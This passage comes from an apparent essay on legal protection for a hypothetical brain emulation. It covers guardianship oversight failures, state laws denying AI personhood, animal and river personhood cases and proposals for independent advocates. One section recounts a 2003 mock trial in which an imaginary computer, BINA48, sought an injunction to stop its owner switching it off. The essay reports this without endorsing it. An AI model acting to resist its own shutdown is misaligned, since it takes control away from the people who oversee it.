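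The hearing would also expose conflicts of interest. The daughter's lawyer could ask the husband about his life insurance, and his lawyer could ask her about the money she stands to inherit. The court evaluator could report on both of them and on the laboratory.

Judges often appoint a relative as guardian. If the judge chose Mara's husband, the emulation would have a guardian whose voice it recognises, and he would have to report every year on what he had done. A stranger would have nothing to inherit but would need months to learn what frightens the emulation in the evenings. Whether anyone reads the guardian's reports may matter more than who the guardian is.

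### Whether anybody reads the reports

In New York City, examiners often don't review guardians' reports in time. In an investigation that began in March 2024, ProPublica found that 157 examiners were responsible for the reports on 17,411 people under guardianship, about 111 people each. Roughly a dozen judges checked the examiners' work. The annual reviews could take years to complete, so judges did not know how the people under guardianship were doing.

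Examiners sometimes pointed out possible problems, but judges still failed to act on conduct that ProPublica called unequivocally improper. Lawyers and researchers blamed heavy caseloads and a shortage of guardians willing to take difficult cases. Nina Kohn, a guardianship scholar at Syracuse University, said "the easiest way to reduce the workload is not to look for problems".

Guardians also file financial reports late. Newsday describes a review of these reports in 14 New York counties by Jean Callahan and Raquel Romanick. The first report was an average of 111 days late in Nassau County and 162 days late in Suffolk County. Callahan and Romanick found no financial accounting in 22% of the Nassau files and 29% of the Suffolk files.

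In one of the worst cases, according to ProPublica, a company with about 400 people in its care placed a woman in a dilapidated, rat-infested house in Queens. She lived there for years, often without heat, while the company took $450 a month from her small income and ignored her complaints. An executive declined to discuss individual clients but said court examiners scrutinised the company's reports.

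The figures show that a court can appoint a guardian and then have little idea what he is doing. None of this evidence shows how often guardians mistreat people, because journalists look for bad cases and a late report may come from a careful guardian who dislikes paperwork.

An emulation's guardian might be easier to supervise, because software could check the logs every night for missing reports or unexplained restarts. But neglect would be easier to hide, because nobody passing a server would hear that the emulation on it was frightened, while a neighbour may notice that a person's house has no heating. Delays could also be much longer for an emulation that runs faster than normal. If the laboratory ran an emulation at ten times normal speed, and its guardian's first report came as late as Suffolk's average, the emulation would have lived through almost seven years by the time the report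 arrived.

Finding a guardian may be difficult. ProPublica reports that private attorneys often refuse people without substantial assets, and that two of the few nonprofits that accept them had closed for lack of money. In 2025, New York had about 30,000 people under guardianship and budgeted $1 million for the system, which was for a telephone hotline. According to ProPublica, a state task force recommended spending at least $15 million a year. An emulation whose trust had spent its money on hardware could have the same difficulty as a patient with no savings. The laboratory might offer to pay the guardian, but he would then depend for income on the laboratory he was supposed to oversee.

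### Why a court might refuse to hear the case

New York's statute allows a court to appoint a guardian "for a person", and the English Act applies to a person who lacks capacity. The petitioner in Mara's case would therefore have to say which person needs a guardian. That person could hardly be Mara, because she would be legally dead and guardianship ends at death. So the petitioner would have to persuade the judge that the emulation is a legal person, whether or not it is Mara.

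An emulation would not have to be human to be a legal person. Liebman (2026) explains in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that on the dominant theory, a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties, including corporations, ships and municipalities. A rival account, the bundle theory, treats personhood as a cluster of separate rights and liabilities. The bundle theory would suit an emulation better, because a legislature could give it the few rights it needs, such as a hearing before anyone deletes it, without deciding whether it can also vote or marry. On either theory, somebody with authority has to grant the rights, and nobody has yet granted any to an emulation.

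The closest existing comparison to an emulation is probably the brain organoid, a small piece of neural tissue grown from human stem cells. *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications* (Kataoka, Lee and Sawai, 2024) reports that organoids are legally the property of the researchers and their institutions, not of the cell donors. No organoid, however mature, could be a natural person under current law, because it was not born. An emulation has not been born either, and as software on the laboratory's own computers it looks even more like the laboratory's property.

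Kataoka and colleagues think that the law may eventually have to change for organoids. Many countries treat a human being as dead once the brain has permanently lost the ability to integrate the body, and some bioethicists count a human body with even minimal consciousness as a living individual. A conscious organoid might therefore count as a living individual too. A lawyer for Mara's emulation could borrow this argument, but it would be weaker there because an emulation, unlike an organoid, is not living human tissue.

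An emulation treated as property would still have some protection. If the laboratory and Mara's estate were disputing ownership, a judge could order the laboratory to preserve the files until the case ended. But the judge would be protecting the owner's interests, and an owner may not object to a frightened emulation running every evening.

### State laws that deny personhood to AI

Several American states have tried to stop judges from recognising artificial intelligence as a person. At least nine state legislatures had introduced or enacted laws on AI personhood or consciousness by June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The sponsors had concerns other than brain emulations in mind. Liebman describes an Idaho legislator warning of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Oklahoma's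 sponsor wanted to keep companies from blaming accidents on their software.

Idaho was the first state to deny personhood to artificial intelligence by law. Its governor signed the bill in March 2022 and it took effect that July, according to LegiScan's *ID H0720* (2022). Idaho Code's *Personhood Status*, which remains in the 2026 code, denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". It preserves the status of corporations and other entities the state already recognised, and it does not define artificial intelligence.

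Utah's law is more thorough. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), in effect since May 2024, forbids courts, the legislature, local councils and rule-making agencies from granting legal personhood to eleven kinds of thing, or recognising it in them, including artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, land, weather and plants. The chapter defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens* but does not define artificial intelligence.

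A lawyer for Mara's emulation might argue that its intelligence isn't artificial, since it came from a human brain and no engineer designed it. The laboratory could reply that copying the brain into software was artificial enough, or that a computer is an inanimate object in any case. The final item on Utah's list covers other members of a "taxonomic domain", biologists' term for the broadest groups of living things, so it probably doesn't reach software. Liebman quotes the sponsor's summary of the bill: "It identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it." Utah's wording leaves some room for argument, but the emulation would probably lose.

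Tennessee law leaves almost no room for a court to appoint a guardian for an emulation. According to FastDemocracy (2025), a law the state enacted in April 2026 excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines of any kind from the meaning of "person" throughout the state's code. A whole-brain emulation is a software program, whatever else it may be. The law firm Orrick, which gives the effective date as 23 April, reads the law as also excluding artificial intelligence from "human being", "life" and "natural person".

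North Dakota often appears on lists of these states, but Liebman points out that its legislature removed the outright prohibition from its 2023 bill before passing it. The bill kept only a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's code. That definition could still matter because a judge would use it to read a guardianship statute.

Ohio's bill, which is not law, would also apply to an emulation. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI broadly enough to cover any program or machine that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions", such as learning, which an emulation is designed to do. The bill would declare AI systems nonsentient, and Strohacker (2025), in *Bill Analysis*, notes that it would also stop them from marrying or owning property. Mara's husband could not then be the emulation's spouse, whatever he believed about its identity. The bill had not left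 its committee by April 2026, according to the Ohio House's *House Bill 469*, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the legislative session ends this month.

Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it stalled in the Senate (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). In September, a Kentucky representative announced a bill that would prevent AI from being considered a person and stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

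The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) challenges Utah's law as vague and unconstitutional. The organisation, which litigates on behalf of animals, argues in part that the legislature has intruded on the work of judges. The case was still pending in June 2026.

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) makes a serious case for denying personhood to AI. It argues that today's artificial neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture, and that even if advanced systems are conscious, the swarm-like way they operate makes them unsuitable for personhood. The first argument would not easily apply to software that reproduces the causal workings of a human brain. The second might apply if a laboratory ran twenty copies of one scan and a court had to decide whether they were one person or twenty.

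The Regulatory Review objects that none of these laws expires or requires anyone to look at the science again. It suggests a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies found that scientific understanding had materially changed. A working human emulation would be a good reason for such a review, but a review takes time, and the first damaged emulation might need a representative within a week.

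### Representatives for animals, embryos and a river

People have already asked courts and legislatures to appoint representatives for beings and things that cannot speak for themselves. In 2007, campaigners in Austria asked a district court to appoint a guardian for Hiasl, a chimpanzee whose sanctuary was running out of money. They wanted someone who could accept donations on his behalf and prevent his sale. Austrian law required a ward to be mentally disabled or in imminent danger, and the judge refused because Hiasl was neither. Higher courts rejected the appeals, ruling that the campaigners had no standing to bring them. The case ended in the Austrian courts in 2008 without a decision on whether a chimpanzee could be a person.

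The first judge's reason would not prevent a court from appointing a guardian for Mara's emulation, since the emulation needs one because it is impaired. The later courts' reason might prevent it. If the emulation does not legally exist, it has no legal relatives, and a judge could decide that nobody is entitled to petition on its behalf.

New York's highest court gave a clearer answer in the case of Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. The Nonhuman Rights Project hoped to move her to a sanctuary and sought a writ of habeas corpus, an order that makes a custodian justify holding someone. The group didn't need to become her guardian, because New York allows others to seek the writ for a prisoner. But in 2022 the court ruled by five votes to two that habeas corpus protects human beings and not animals, however intelligent. The majority thought any change was a matter for the legislature. Liebman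 thinks judges should stop leaving this question to legislators, given how those in Idaho and Utah answered it.

A 1986 Louisiana statute made an embryo outside the womb a "juridical person", or legal person, and prohibited the intentional destruction of a viable one. If the patients who had created the embryo did not identify themselves, their doctor became its temporary guardian. A court could also appoint a curator to protect its rights. A frozen embryo resembles a paused emulation in some practical ways. A laboratory made and stores it, it can't express a wish, and people may disagree about whether destroying it would harm anyone. Because the same statute made the embryo a person and provided for a curator, the curator did not have to prove personhood in court.

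But the statute also described the embryo as a human being, so it was not neutral about moral status. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, which compares the legal treatment of embryos and AI, notes that Utah's homicide law counts an unborn child at any stage of development as a human being. Utah evidently gives more weight to human biology than to mental ability, and an emulation would have some or all of the mental ability but not the biology.

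New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, as part of a settlement with the Māori of the region. Two people, one nominated by the Māori groups with interests in the river and one by the government, act in its name and must protect its health and well-being. The Act reflects a Māori understanding of the river as a living whole, and nobody had to show that the river could feel anything. Kataoka and colleagues cite rivers as evidence that the law can grant personhood because of what a society values. A legislature could grant it to emulations in the same way, without first settling whether they are conscious.

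The chimpanzee Hiasl and the elephant Happy had to count as persons before anyone could act for them, and courts did not recognize them as persons. Legislatures gave the embryo and the river personhood and a representative together. The law can sometimes let someone act for an animal without making it a person. New York lets people leave money in trust for a pet's care, and if the owner named nobody to enforce the trust, a court can appoint someone, even though the pet remains property.

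A similar law could let a court appoint someone to enforce a trust for Mara's emulation, even in a state that refuses to call it a person. The enforcer could insist that the money be spent on a better simulated body, or object if the laboratory spent it on experiments, but would have no say over anything the trust did not mention. The legislature could extend this authority by requiring the enforcer's consent to certain acts, as a limit on what the laboratory may do with its property. This would arguably not conflict even with Utah's law, which concerns personhood, not representation.

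### Rothblatt's mock trial

Lawyers argued a case like this in a mock hearing at an International Bar Association conference in San Francisco in 2003. Rothblatt represented BINA48, an imaginary customer-service computer that had learned its owner planned to switch it off and reuse its parts, and had emailed lawyers for help. Rothblatt asked for an injunction to stop the company from disconnecting it. The audience, acting as the jury, sided with the computer. The lawyer playing the judge set the verdict aside because he doubted that a court could give a computer standing to sue unless the legislature acted first.

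A mock trial has no legal authority, and conference guests who have just heard Rothblatt argue are not a typical jury. But the mock judge reached much the same conclusion as New York's highest court did about Happy nineteen years later. The two results suggest that public sympathy would not be enough to get an emulation a guardian, and that its supporters should ask a legislature to provide for one before the first scan.

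Unlike Mara's emulation, BINA48 could also understand the threat and write to a lawyer. An emulation that forgets the question within seconds would never ask for help. If courts acted only when an emulation complained, they would miss the emulations that most need a guardian. The law would therefore have to require someone else, most obviously the laboratory, to notify a court, with a penalty for failing to do so.

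### Supported decisions and Article 12

Some disability-rights advocates object to guardianship even when it works as intended. Guardians have sent disabled people to institutions they hated and stopped them from marrying or spending their own money. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have the same legal capacity as everyone else, meaning the right to have their own decisions count in law, and requires states to give them the support they need to exercise that right. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that states must replace substituted decision-making, in which a guardian decides for someone, with supported decision-making, in which others help the person decide.

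A supporter might explain a lease to a friend in simple words, or tell a bank what the friend's gestures mean, but the friend still decides. New York passed a law in 2022 that recognises formal supported decision-making agreements. The United Kingdom has ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, although its courts still appoint deputies. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

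The people the convention protects are persons whose decisions the law has too often ignored, and a guardian takes legal capacity away from them. An emulation that the law treats as property has no legal capacity to lose, and a guardian might be the first person with any duty to listen to it. The objection would become important, though, as soon as a legislature allowed guardians for emulations. Appointing a guardian may cost less than repairing a speech program, so a court should ask what help the laboratory has tried before letting anyone else decide for the emulation.

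A supporter can't help a patient in a coma to choose. The committee says that when no amount of help produces a decision, others should follow the "best interpretation" of the patient's will and preferences, not their own view of her best interests. Critics, including Melvyn Freeman and colleagues in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015, reply that some people cannot decide at certain times even with support, and that forbidding anyone to decide for them could deprive them of treatment they need. Also, if a supporter interprets silence as consent to surgery, the supporter has made the decision, and calling it the patient's own is misleading and makes it harder to hold anyone responsible.

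The committee's answer works best for a patient whose family can describe what she believed. If an emulation is a new person and has never shown a preference, a supporter has no will to interpret. A court-supervised guardian who openly judges what would be good for the emulation then seems safer than a supporter who attributes the choice to it.

Mara's emulation does seem to have preferences, such as for her husband's company. A court could follow those preferences on who visits and what the simulated room is like, and give a guardian authority only over decisions that the emulation cannot make with help. Article 12 also requires safeguards so that measures last for the shortest time possible and an independent body reviews them regularly. An emulation's guardianship order might expire after a year, or as soon as engineers restored enough memory for someone to ask the emulation again.

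## Independent advocates for emulations

An advocate for Mara's emulation would mostly investigate and argue, while a guardian would make the decisions. The advocate would spend time with the emulation, read its records, tell the decision-maker what it seemed to want and what might harm it, and object if ignored. Even an emulation with a conscientious proxy might need an advocate. Mara's husband cannot bear to lose the emulation, her daughter stands to inherit, the laboratory wants data, and a professional guardian may have a hundred other people to look after.

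Metzinger, in *Two Principles for Robot Ethics* (2013), argues that legal and political institutions must represent the interests of any artificial being that can suffer. He predicts that the first such beings would probably be half-deaf, half-blind and prone to negative emotions because of engineering errors, and that their makers might not recognise those emotions. An advocate who was not also running experiments would have time to look for them.

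### What makes an advocate independent

An advocate's independence depends less on her character than on who appoints her, who pays her and who can dismiss her. If a laboratory's director can dismiss its emulation welfare officer for objecting to an experiment, she is not independent, even if she is brave and does excellent work. An advocate also has to see things for herself, because one who knows only what the laboratory tells her will tend to agree with it. If nobody listens to her objections, she needs to be able to take them elsewhere, ultimately to a court.

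Lawmakers have answered these questions differently for different groups. England's Independent Mental Capacity Advocates represent people who lack capacity when hospitals and councils make serious decisions about them. In the United States, a guardian ad litem represents a child's interests in a court case and, despite the title, usually has no power over the child's daily life. American research rules require an advocate for each ward of the state who takes part in certain risky studies (45 CFR 46.409). American hospitals that transplant organs from living donors must provide an advocate for the donors (42 CFR 482.98).

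| | Who appoints | Who pays and can dismiss | What the advocate can see | Access to a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental capacity advocate (England) | The hospital or council, from advocates the council has approved | The council pays and can withdraw its approval | The person, in private, and records that their holder considers relevant | Yes, on the same terms as a carer |
| Guardian ad litem | The judge | Public funds or, in many custody cases, the parents; the judge can dismiss | Whatever the court's order covers | Already part of the case |
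| Advocate for a ward in research | The review board requires the appointment | The rule doesn't say | The rule doesn't say | None in the rule |
| Living donor's advocate | The transplant hospital | Usually the hospital, as employer | The rule doesn't say | None in the rule |

Formally, the guardian ad litem is the most independent of these advocates, because she reports to the judge who appoints her. The living donor's advocate is the least independent, because she usually works for the hospital that hopes to perform the transplant. A living donor can make up for this by withdrawing his consent and leaving. Mara's emulation can't do that, so its advocate would need much stronger protection than the donor's advocate does.

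### England's advocates

Disability organisations lobbied for a right to advocacy while Parliament was debating the Mental Capacity Act, according to Cardiff University, and the government responded with the English scheme. Section 37 of the Act requires a health service body to call in an advocate before it provides, withholds or withdraws serious treatment. This duty applies only if the patient lacks capacity and has nobody suitable to consult except paid staff. Doctors can go ahead without an advocate in an emergency. Treatment counts as serious if its benefits and risks are finely balanced, the choice between treatments is finely balanced, or serious consequences are likely. Most attempts to repair an emulation's memory would meet that definition.

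Taken literally, though, this rule would leave Mara's emulation without an advocate, because the laboratory could consult her husband and daughter. The scheme treats an advocate mainly as a substitute for a family, which suits a patient whose relatives are absent. But Mara's relatives disagree with each other and have inheritances and insurance payments at stake. England makes an exception for suspected abuse or neglect, where a council can appoint an advocate even for someone with a family. A law for emulations should extend that exception to every case. The American rule for wards already requires an advocate in addition to any guardian.

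Section 35 of the Act, *Appointment of independent mental capacity advocates*, allows the advocate to interview the person in private and to copy those health and care records that the record holder thinks may be relevant. If the same wording applied to an emulation, the laboratory could choose which logs she saw. Under the same section, the advocate should be independent of the decision-maker only "so far as practicable". This qualification matters because a council arranges and pays for the service, and may also decide where the advocate's client will live.

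*The Mental Capacity Act 2005 (Independent Mental Capacity Advocates) (General) Regulations 2006* (BAILII, 2006) sets out the advocate's duties in England. The advocate must check how much help the person has had to take part in the decision, work out what the person would probably want if capable, find out what alternatives exist, and consider whether another medical opinion would help. She then writes a report, which the hospital must take into account but need not follow. If the hospital rejects her advice, she can challenge the decision as a carer could, and she can also challenge the finding that the person lacks capacity.

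*The Seventh Year of the Independent Mental Capacity Advocacy (IMCA) Service* (Gordon, 2015) describes the case of a middle-aged autistic man who had to leave a mental health unit that was closing. Some of the professionals wanted him in a specialist residential unit. He told his advocate that he wanted a quiet place and more independence, and she persuaded them to let him try supported living, starting with visits and an overnight stay. He moved there and was reportedly very happy. Gordon wrote for the Department of Health, which had an interest in showing the service at its best, so the case shows what an advocate can achieve but not how often. An advocate for Mara's emulation could similarly ask the laboratory to let it spend an evening in a different simulated room, instead of asking it whether it would like one.

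Gordon's figures show how many people never meet an advocate. In the year to March 2014, the service recorded 13,301 referrals, of which 2,132 concerned serious medical treatment. English councils also completed about 88,000 inquiries into suspected abuse or neglect of adults. About 24,000 of these concerned people who lacked capacity, and advocates took part in only about 7% of that group's inquiries. Where records showed what support was available, only about half of the people without capacity had any, whether from an advocate, a relative or a friend. Gordon warns that the database was incomplete and not very reliable. Her figures also don't compare people who had an advocate with similar people who didn't, so they can't show whether advocates improve decisions.

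Part of the problem seems to be that advocates depend on somebody else to call them. Referrals by hospital doctors about serious treatment made up only about 6% of all referrals, and advocates said that many clinicians did not understand the advocate's role. People with dementia accounted for 42% of all referrals but only 21% of those about serious treatment. Gordon suggests that people with learning disabilities may need such treatment more often, or, more worryingly, that doctors may be paying less attention to capacity in patients with dementia. A laboratory could also overlook its duty to call an advocate, and would have a stronger motive to do so. It would be safer for the software to notify the advocate automatically whenever somebody scheduled a change to the emulation.

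The *Independent Mental Capacity Service fifth annual report*, for 2011–12, includes advocates' comments on their cases. One wrote, "I spent more time chasing the decision maker than with the client." Another could not find anyone willing to admit to being the decision-maker. A third met a client whose hospital discharged him before the doctor had found time to talk. Some were pleased to have turned people away as ineligible, including one who called it a fight and was glad to have won. The report uses these comments to illustrate themes and does not present them as typical. Advocates also gave evidence in several Court of Protection cases and started some themselves, but nobody counted how many.

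The same report discusses CC v KK, a 2012 judgment that bears directly on emulations. The Court of Protection held that a council could not fairly assess whether a woman had the capacity to choose where to live until it had given her detailed options. The council had offered her a choice between a nursing home and going home with little help, when it should have described all the help she could have at home. The report concludes that a council should call the advocate as soon as it thinks someone may lack capacity, before anyone makes a final finding. An advocate will then sometimes help a person who turns out to have capacity, but that is better than leaving someone who lacks capacity without an advocate.

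An advocate for an emulation should start just as early. If a laboratory asked an emulation to choose between deletion and staying unchanged, the advocate could point out that it might also try a slower speed, a different body or a written reminder. An assessor who never mentioned those options might conclude that the emulation could not weigh its choices, when it had not known about most of them.

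### Children, research wards and organ donors

To receive federal child-protection grants, American states must appoint a guardian ad litem for the child in any court case about abuse or neglect. The guardian may be a lawyer or a trained volunteer, and is supposed to learn about the child's situation first-hand and recommend what would be best for the child, even if the child wants something else.

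It is not clear that appointing an independent advocate leads to better results. In a 2020 study of Texas foster children, Cynthia Osborne and colleagues found that children with a volunteer court advocate were less likely than others to leave care for a permanent home. Judges tend to give volunteers the harder cases, so the comparison may be unfair to the volunteers. An advocate may also slow a case down for good reasons, for instance by objecting to a child's hasty return to a violent parent. Even with these caveats, the study is a reason not to assume that an advocate will help.

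A guardian ad litem also has to wait for a court case. Mara's emulation might run for years without one, and the laboratory might alter it many times before a judge appointed anybody. The American rule for wards in research is better in this respect, because the advocate serves for as long as the child takes part. The advocate must have suitable experience, agree to act in the child's best interests, and have no other connection with the research, the researchers or the organisation acting as guardian, although she may sit on the review board. One person may advocate for several children.

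Even that strong definition of independence doesn't guarantee that anyone will appoint an advocate. In 2005 the Associated Press reported on AIDS drug trials that had enrolled foster children, mostly in the 1990s. New York City could find records of an advocate for only 142 of the 465 foster children in its trials, although city policy required one for each child. The federal rule covers only riskier research, such as studies that offer the child no direct benefit, so it may not have applied to many of these trials. But a requirement is easy to forget when nobody checks it, and an advocate who was never appointed can't report the problem. A laboratory could set its computers not to start an emulation until the advocate had confirmed her appointment.

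The living donor's advocate, by contrast, advises somebody who can decide for himself, makes sure he understands the operation, and looks out for pressure from his family. The rule bars her from routinely taking part in transplants, but the hospital still chooses her. Jennifer Steel and colleagues surveyed 120 of these advocates in 2012 and found that their selection, training and duties varied considerably. The role is a better model for the period before the scan, when Mara could still ask questions and withdraw. An advocate could have made sure that she understood the five-year research contract, and asked whether she was agreeing to the scan partly because her husband couldn't face losing her.

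### Proposals for brain tissue and digital minds

Nobody has set up an advocate for an emulation, but researchers have discussed something similar for laboratory-grown brain tissue. In 2018, the law professors Farahany and Greely and 15 colleagues asked whether such tissue might one day need "someone loosely akin to a guardian or decision-maker" besides the researchers, and compared this person to a guardian ad litem in a custody dispute. They were writing about research on brain organoids, slices of living brain that surgeons had removed from patients, and animals with transplanted human brain cells. They did not say who would appoint the guardian or what powers the guardian would have.

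Farahany and Greely contributed to an international meeting on organoids at Asilomar, California, in November 2025, but the idea made no apparent progress there. The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* discusses at length whether organoids could become sentient. It records proposals to monitor their size and activity and to define the point at which research would need an ethical review, but leaves the question of what should follow to academic discussion. It never mentions a guardian or advocate for organoids. The advocates who attended spoke for patients and families hoping for treatments and did not want the research to slow down.

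Waiting is defensible for organoids, which have at most a few million neurons and, unless researchers transplant them, no senses. Participants thought that today's organoids were unlikely to be sentient. An emulation would begin as a copy of an adult brain that had been conscious for decades, so there would be no period of gradual growth in which to think about representation. Participants also wanted any oversight to be "light touch" and mostly advisory. That might suit organoid research, where nobody has yet shown that an organoid can suffer, but it would do little for a frightened emulation.

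Rothblatt's proposal, in her essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, comes closer to addressing emulations. If no donor has consented to a mind's creation, she would let a guardian consent and attach conditions. The guardian could be a review board, an attorney or a "certified cyberpsychiatrist", a profession that does not exist yet. The guardian would give approval in stages, perhaps first allowing a small part of the mind to become conscious for a short time, then checking for pain or fear before allowing more.

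This plan assumes that engineers build reasoning, feelings and memories separately and connect them last. A brain scan would supply all three together, so a guardian could limit how long an emulation ran at first but probably not how much of it woke up. Rothblatt's guardian is also a proxy who gives permission, so an advocate would still have to check whether the laboratory kept to the conditions. She expects the first mindclones to arise with little or no formal protection, because regulators will think they are "just code".

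Bostrom and Shulman, who want something like child protection services for digital minds, also suggest that a digital mind could inspect private computers while protecting trade secrets and privacy. The inspector would have full access to the computer, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the visit. Anybody could read its source code to check how it worked. This would address the objections of a laboratory that refuses inspection on grounds of confidentiality. The inspector might need an advocate too, however, and it would be better suited to detecting crimes than to learning what calms a particular emulation, which depends on remembering earlier visits.

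In the near term, Bostrom and Shulman want at least the largest AI organisations to appoint someone to represent the interests of digital minds. The role could at first be part of another job and should become more independent over time. Its holder would start in the same position as the laboratory's welfare officer. Bostrom and Shulman worry that heavy rules would only put the most ethical organisations at a disadvantage, and for today's AI systems, whose moral status is very uncertain, a part-time employee is better than nobody. But a laboratory that scans a human brain knows in advance what kind of mind it is trying to produce, so it has less excuse for starting with the weakest version of the role.

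### Who protects the emulation from its protector

Chomanski doubts that independent advocates would protect emulations effectively. He argues that if we distrust the makers of emulations because they are sometimes selfish or ignorant, we should distrust the advocates for the same reasons. He cites several studies that found no effect of child-protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and anecdotal reports of officials abusing their position. Some scholars strongly criticize the boards that review research on human subjects, and others say there is no workable way to measure how well the boards protect anyone. He also expects protection to work less well for emulations than for children, since parents usually love their children and laboratory staff may not love the emulations they run.

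Chomanski is right that an advocate would be no better than anyone else, but she can still be useful if she lacks the engineers' reasons for overlooking mistreatment. He himself holds that limits on a supplier's discretion make an emulation less vulnerable, and a second person with different interests is such a limit, even if she is fallible. His objection is stronger against an advocate who has a salary but no particular duties, because she would have little reason to mistreat the emulation but also little reason to visit it. New York's unread guardianship reports suggest that such an advocate would be more likely to neglect the emulation than to mistreat it.

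Chomanski would rather make protection profitable, by having emulations earn money and pay competing agencies to protect them. Unhappy clients could switch agencies, so each agency would have a reason to look for badly protected emulations among its rivals' clients. He admits that this is only a sketch. It requires clients who can earn, sign contracts and notice when an agency is failing them, and Mara's emulation can do none of these.

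In a footnote, he adds that if emulation preserves personal identity, people could hire an agency before their scan. Mara might have done this with the money she left in trust. But her emulation could never leave an agency that neglected it. The agency would receive the same fee whether it visited every week or never, and it would not face the threat of losing customers that is supposed to keep agencies honest. Her daughter or a court could have the power to change agencies, but the agency would then have reason to please them instead of the emulation.

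### Paying outsiders to sue

For emulations of animals such as cats and dogs, Chomanski instead suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of an abused emulation and keep part of the damages, because these emulations could not easily communicate their choices or sign contracts. An impaired human emulation may have the same difficulties, so his proposal extends naturally to Mara's emulation, although he does not extend it himself. The extension also raises a new problem, because a human emulation might recover and object that a stranger had settled its claim for much less than it was worth.

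American law already has a similar arrangement in the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue someone for defrauding the federal government and, if the case succeeds, usually receive between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. This encourages insiders to come forward, and they are the people most likely to know what happens on a laboratory's servers. A technician who reads the logs, for example, can notice distress in an emulation that other staff would miss.

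Chomanski concedes that his proposal creates a perverse incentive, because people who profit from lawsuits over abuse would profit from abuse. Few would torment an emulation for money, but they might more realistically delay reporting abuse. A technician who noticed in March that an emulation was in distress could have a more valuable case by saying nothing until September. Chomanski replies that companies selling liability insurance to laboratories might help limit such temptations. Insurers would have reason to inspect laboratories and charge careless ones more, but they would also save money if abuse went undiscovered, because they pay only when someone proves it.

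A fixed reward for prompt reporting would remove much of the temptation to wait while damages grow. The technician would gain nothing by waiting from March to September, and she would lose the reward if the logs showed that she had known for months. The damages could go into the emulation's trust. Even then, lawsuits would come after the harm, and lawyers would prefer dramatic cases with large damages to the case of an emulation that was merely lonely. Letting outsiders sue would be a useful check on lazy advocates, but emulations would still need good ones.

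### What an emulation's advocate would need

A workable role for an advocate would combine parts of existing ones. Like a guardian ad litem, she should be appointed by a court or public body, and only that body should be able to dismiss her. Like an advocate for a ward in research, she should serve in addition to any proxy, and for as long as the emulation exists, including while it is paused. The laboratory can reasonably bear the cost, but it should pay several years' fees into a public fund before the scan so that it cannot stop her salary after a critical report. A ban on working for the laboratory afterwards would also help, since an advocate who hopes for a job there may hold back criticism.

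The advocate would need full read-only access to the logs. These should record the emulation's running speed, every pause and restart, every copy the laboratory started, who visited, and any change to the emulation's mind, body or surroundings. The system should send her a copy of each entry as it is written, so that nobody could later change the record unnoticed. Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, suggests tamper-resistant hardware for emulations, which would make it harder to alter one secretly.

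Full access would reduce the emulation's privacy, because detailed recordings of its brain activity might one day reveal memories that Mara never wanted to share. The advocate could normally read only the record of what the laboratory did, and open the brain recordings when she had a specific reason, such as checking whether a pleasant simulated face hid fear.

The private interview that English advocates rely on would be difficult to arrange for an emulation. A nurse can give a patient privacy by leaving the room, but a laboratory that can log every simulated neuron could still learn what the emulation said. For the interview to be private, the recording would have to go only to the advocate or the court. One way to do this might be to run the emulation on somebody else's computers for an hour. The move might distress an easily frightened emulation unless its simulated surroundings stayed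 the same.

An advocate needs advance notice of changes as much as she needs access, because if she learns of a memory alteration from the next day's log, she can only object after it has happened. The laboratory should tell her about any planned change to the emulation's mind, speed, body or regular visitors, and about any plan to copy, pause or delete it, early enough for her to see the emulation on good days and bad ones. Emergencies should be an exception, as they are in English hospitals, but the laboratory should save the emulation's state before acting and give its reasons within hours, and someone should count how many emergencies it has each year.

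A social worker who is skilled at understanding frightened people may not know what a log entry means. If the laboratory's engineers explained it to her, she would depend on them for her understanding of their own work. Her budget should therefore pay for an independent engineer, and occasionally for a neurologist who could say whether a proposed repair was likely to change more than the emulation's memory.

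Finally, the advocate would need standing to ask a judge to halt what the laboratory was doing. A statute would have to grant this standing, because a court might otherwise decide that nobody can bring a case for an emulation, as Austrian courts did for the chimpanzee Hiasl. The judge would also have to be available quickly, since an emulation running at ten times normal speed would live through about a month over a three-day weekend. Giving the advocate a veto would be faster, but it would make her one of the decision-makers.

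She should also have to tell the judge which act she wants to stop, and what would happen to the emulation in the meantime. Stopping an experiment is different from pausing the emulation, and an order to "stop everything" might interrupt a repair halfway through or cut off the husband's visits.

The advocate should also report what the emulation seems to want separately from what she thinks would be good for it. *Making decisions*, the British government's guide to the English scheme, mentions "non-instructed advocacy", in which an advocate represents someone who cannot tell her what to argue. That advocate could easily argue for her own opinion instead. English law guards against this when a hospital or care home wants to confine someone who lacks capacity. Gordon explains that if the person wants to appeal, the advocate must pursue the appeal even if she believes the confinement is best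 for them. So if Mara's emulation kept asking to leave its simulated room, its advocate should tell the court that, even if she thought the room was the only place where it felt safe.

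## What a proxy may agree to in research

Mara's laboratory wants to study her emulation, and a proxy has to answer its requests. A proxy has less authority over research than over treatment. If a surgeon proposes an operation, the proxy can consider whether it will do the patient more good than harm. Taking a blood sample for a study usually does the patient slight harm and no good, because the knowledge will help other people. A volunteer who can decide for herself may accept that harm out of generosity, but a proxy would be accepting it for a patient who has not made that choice.

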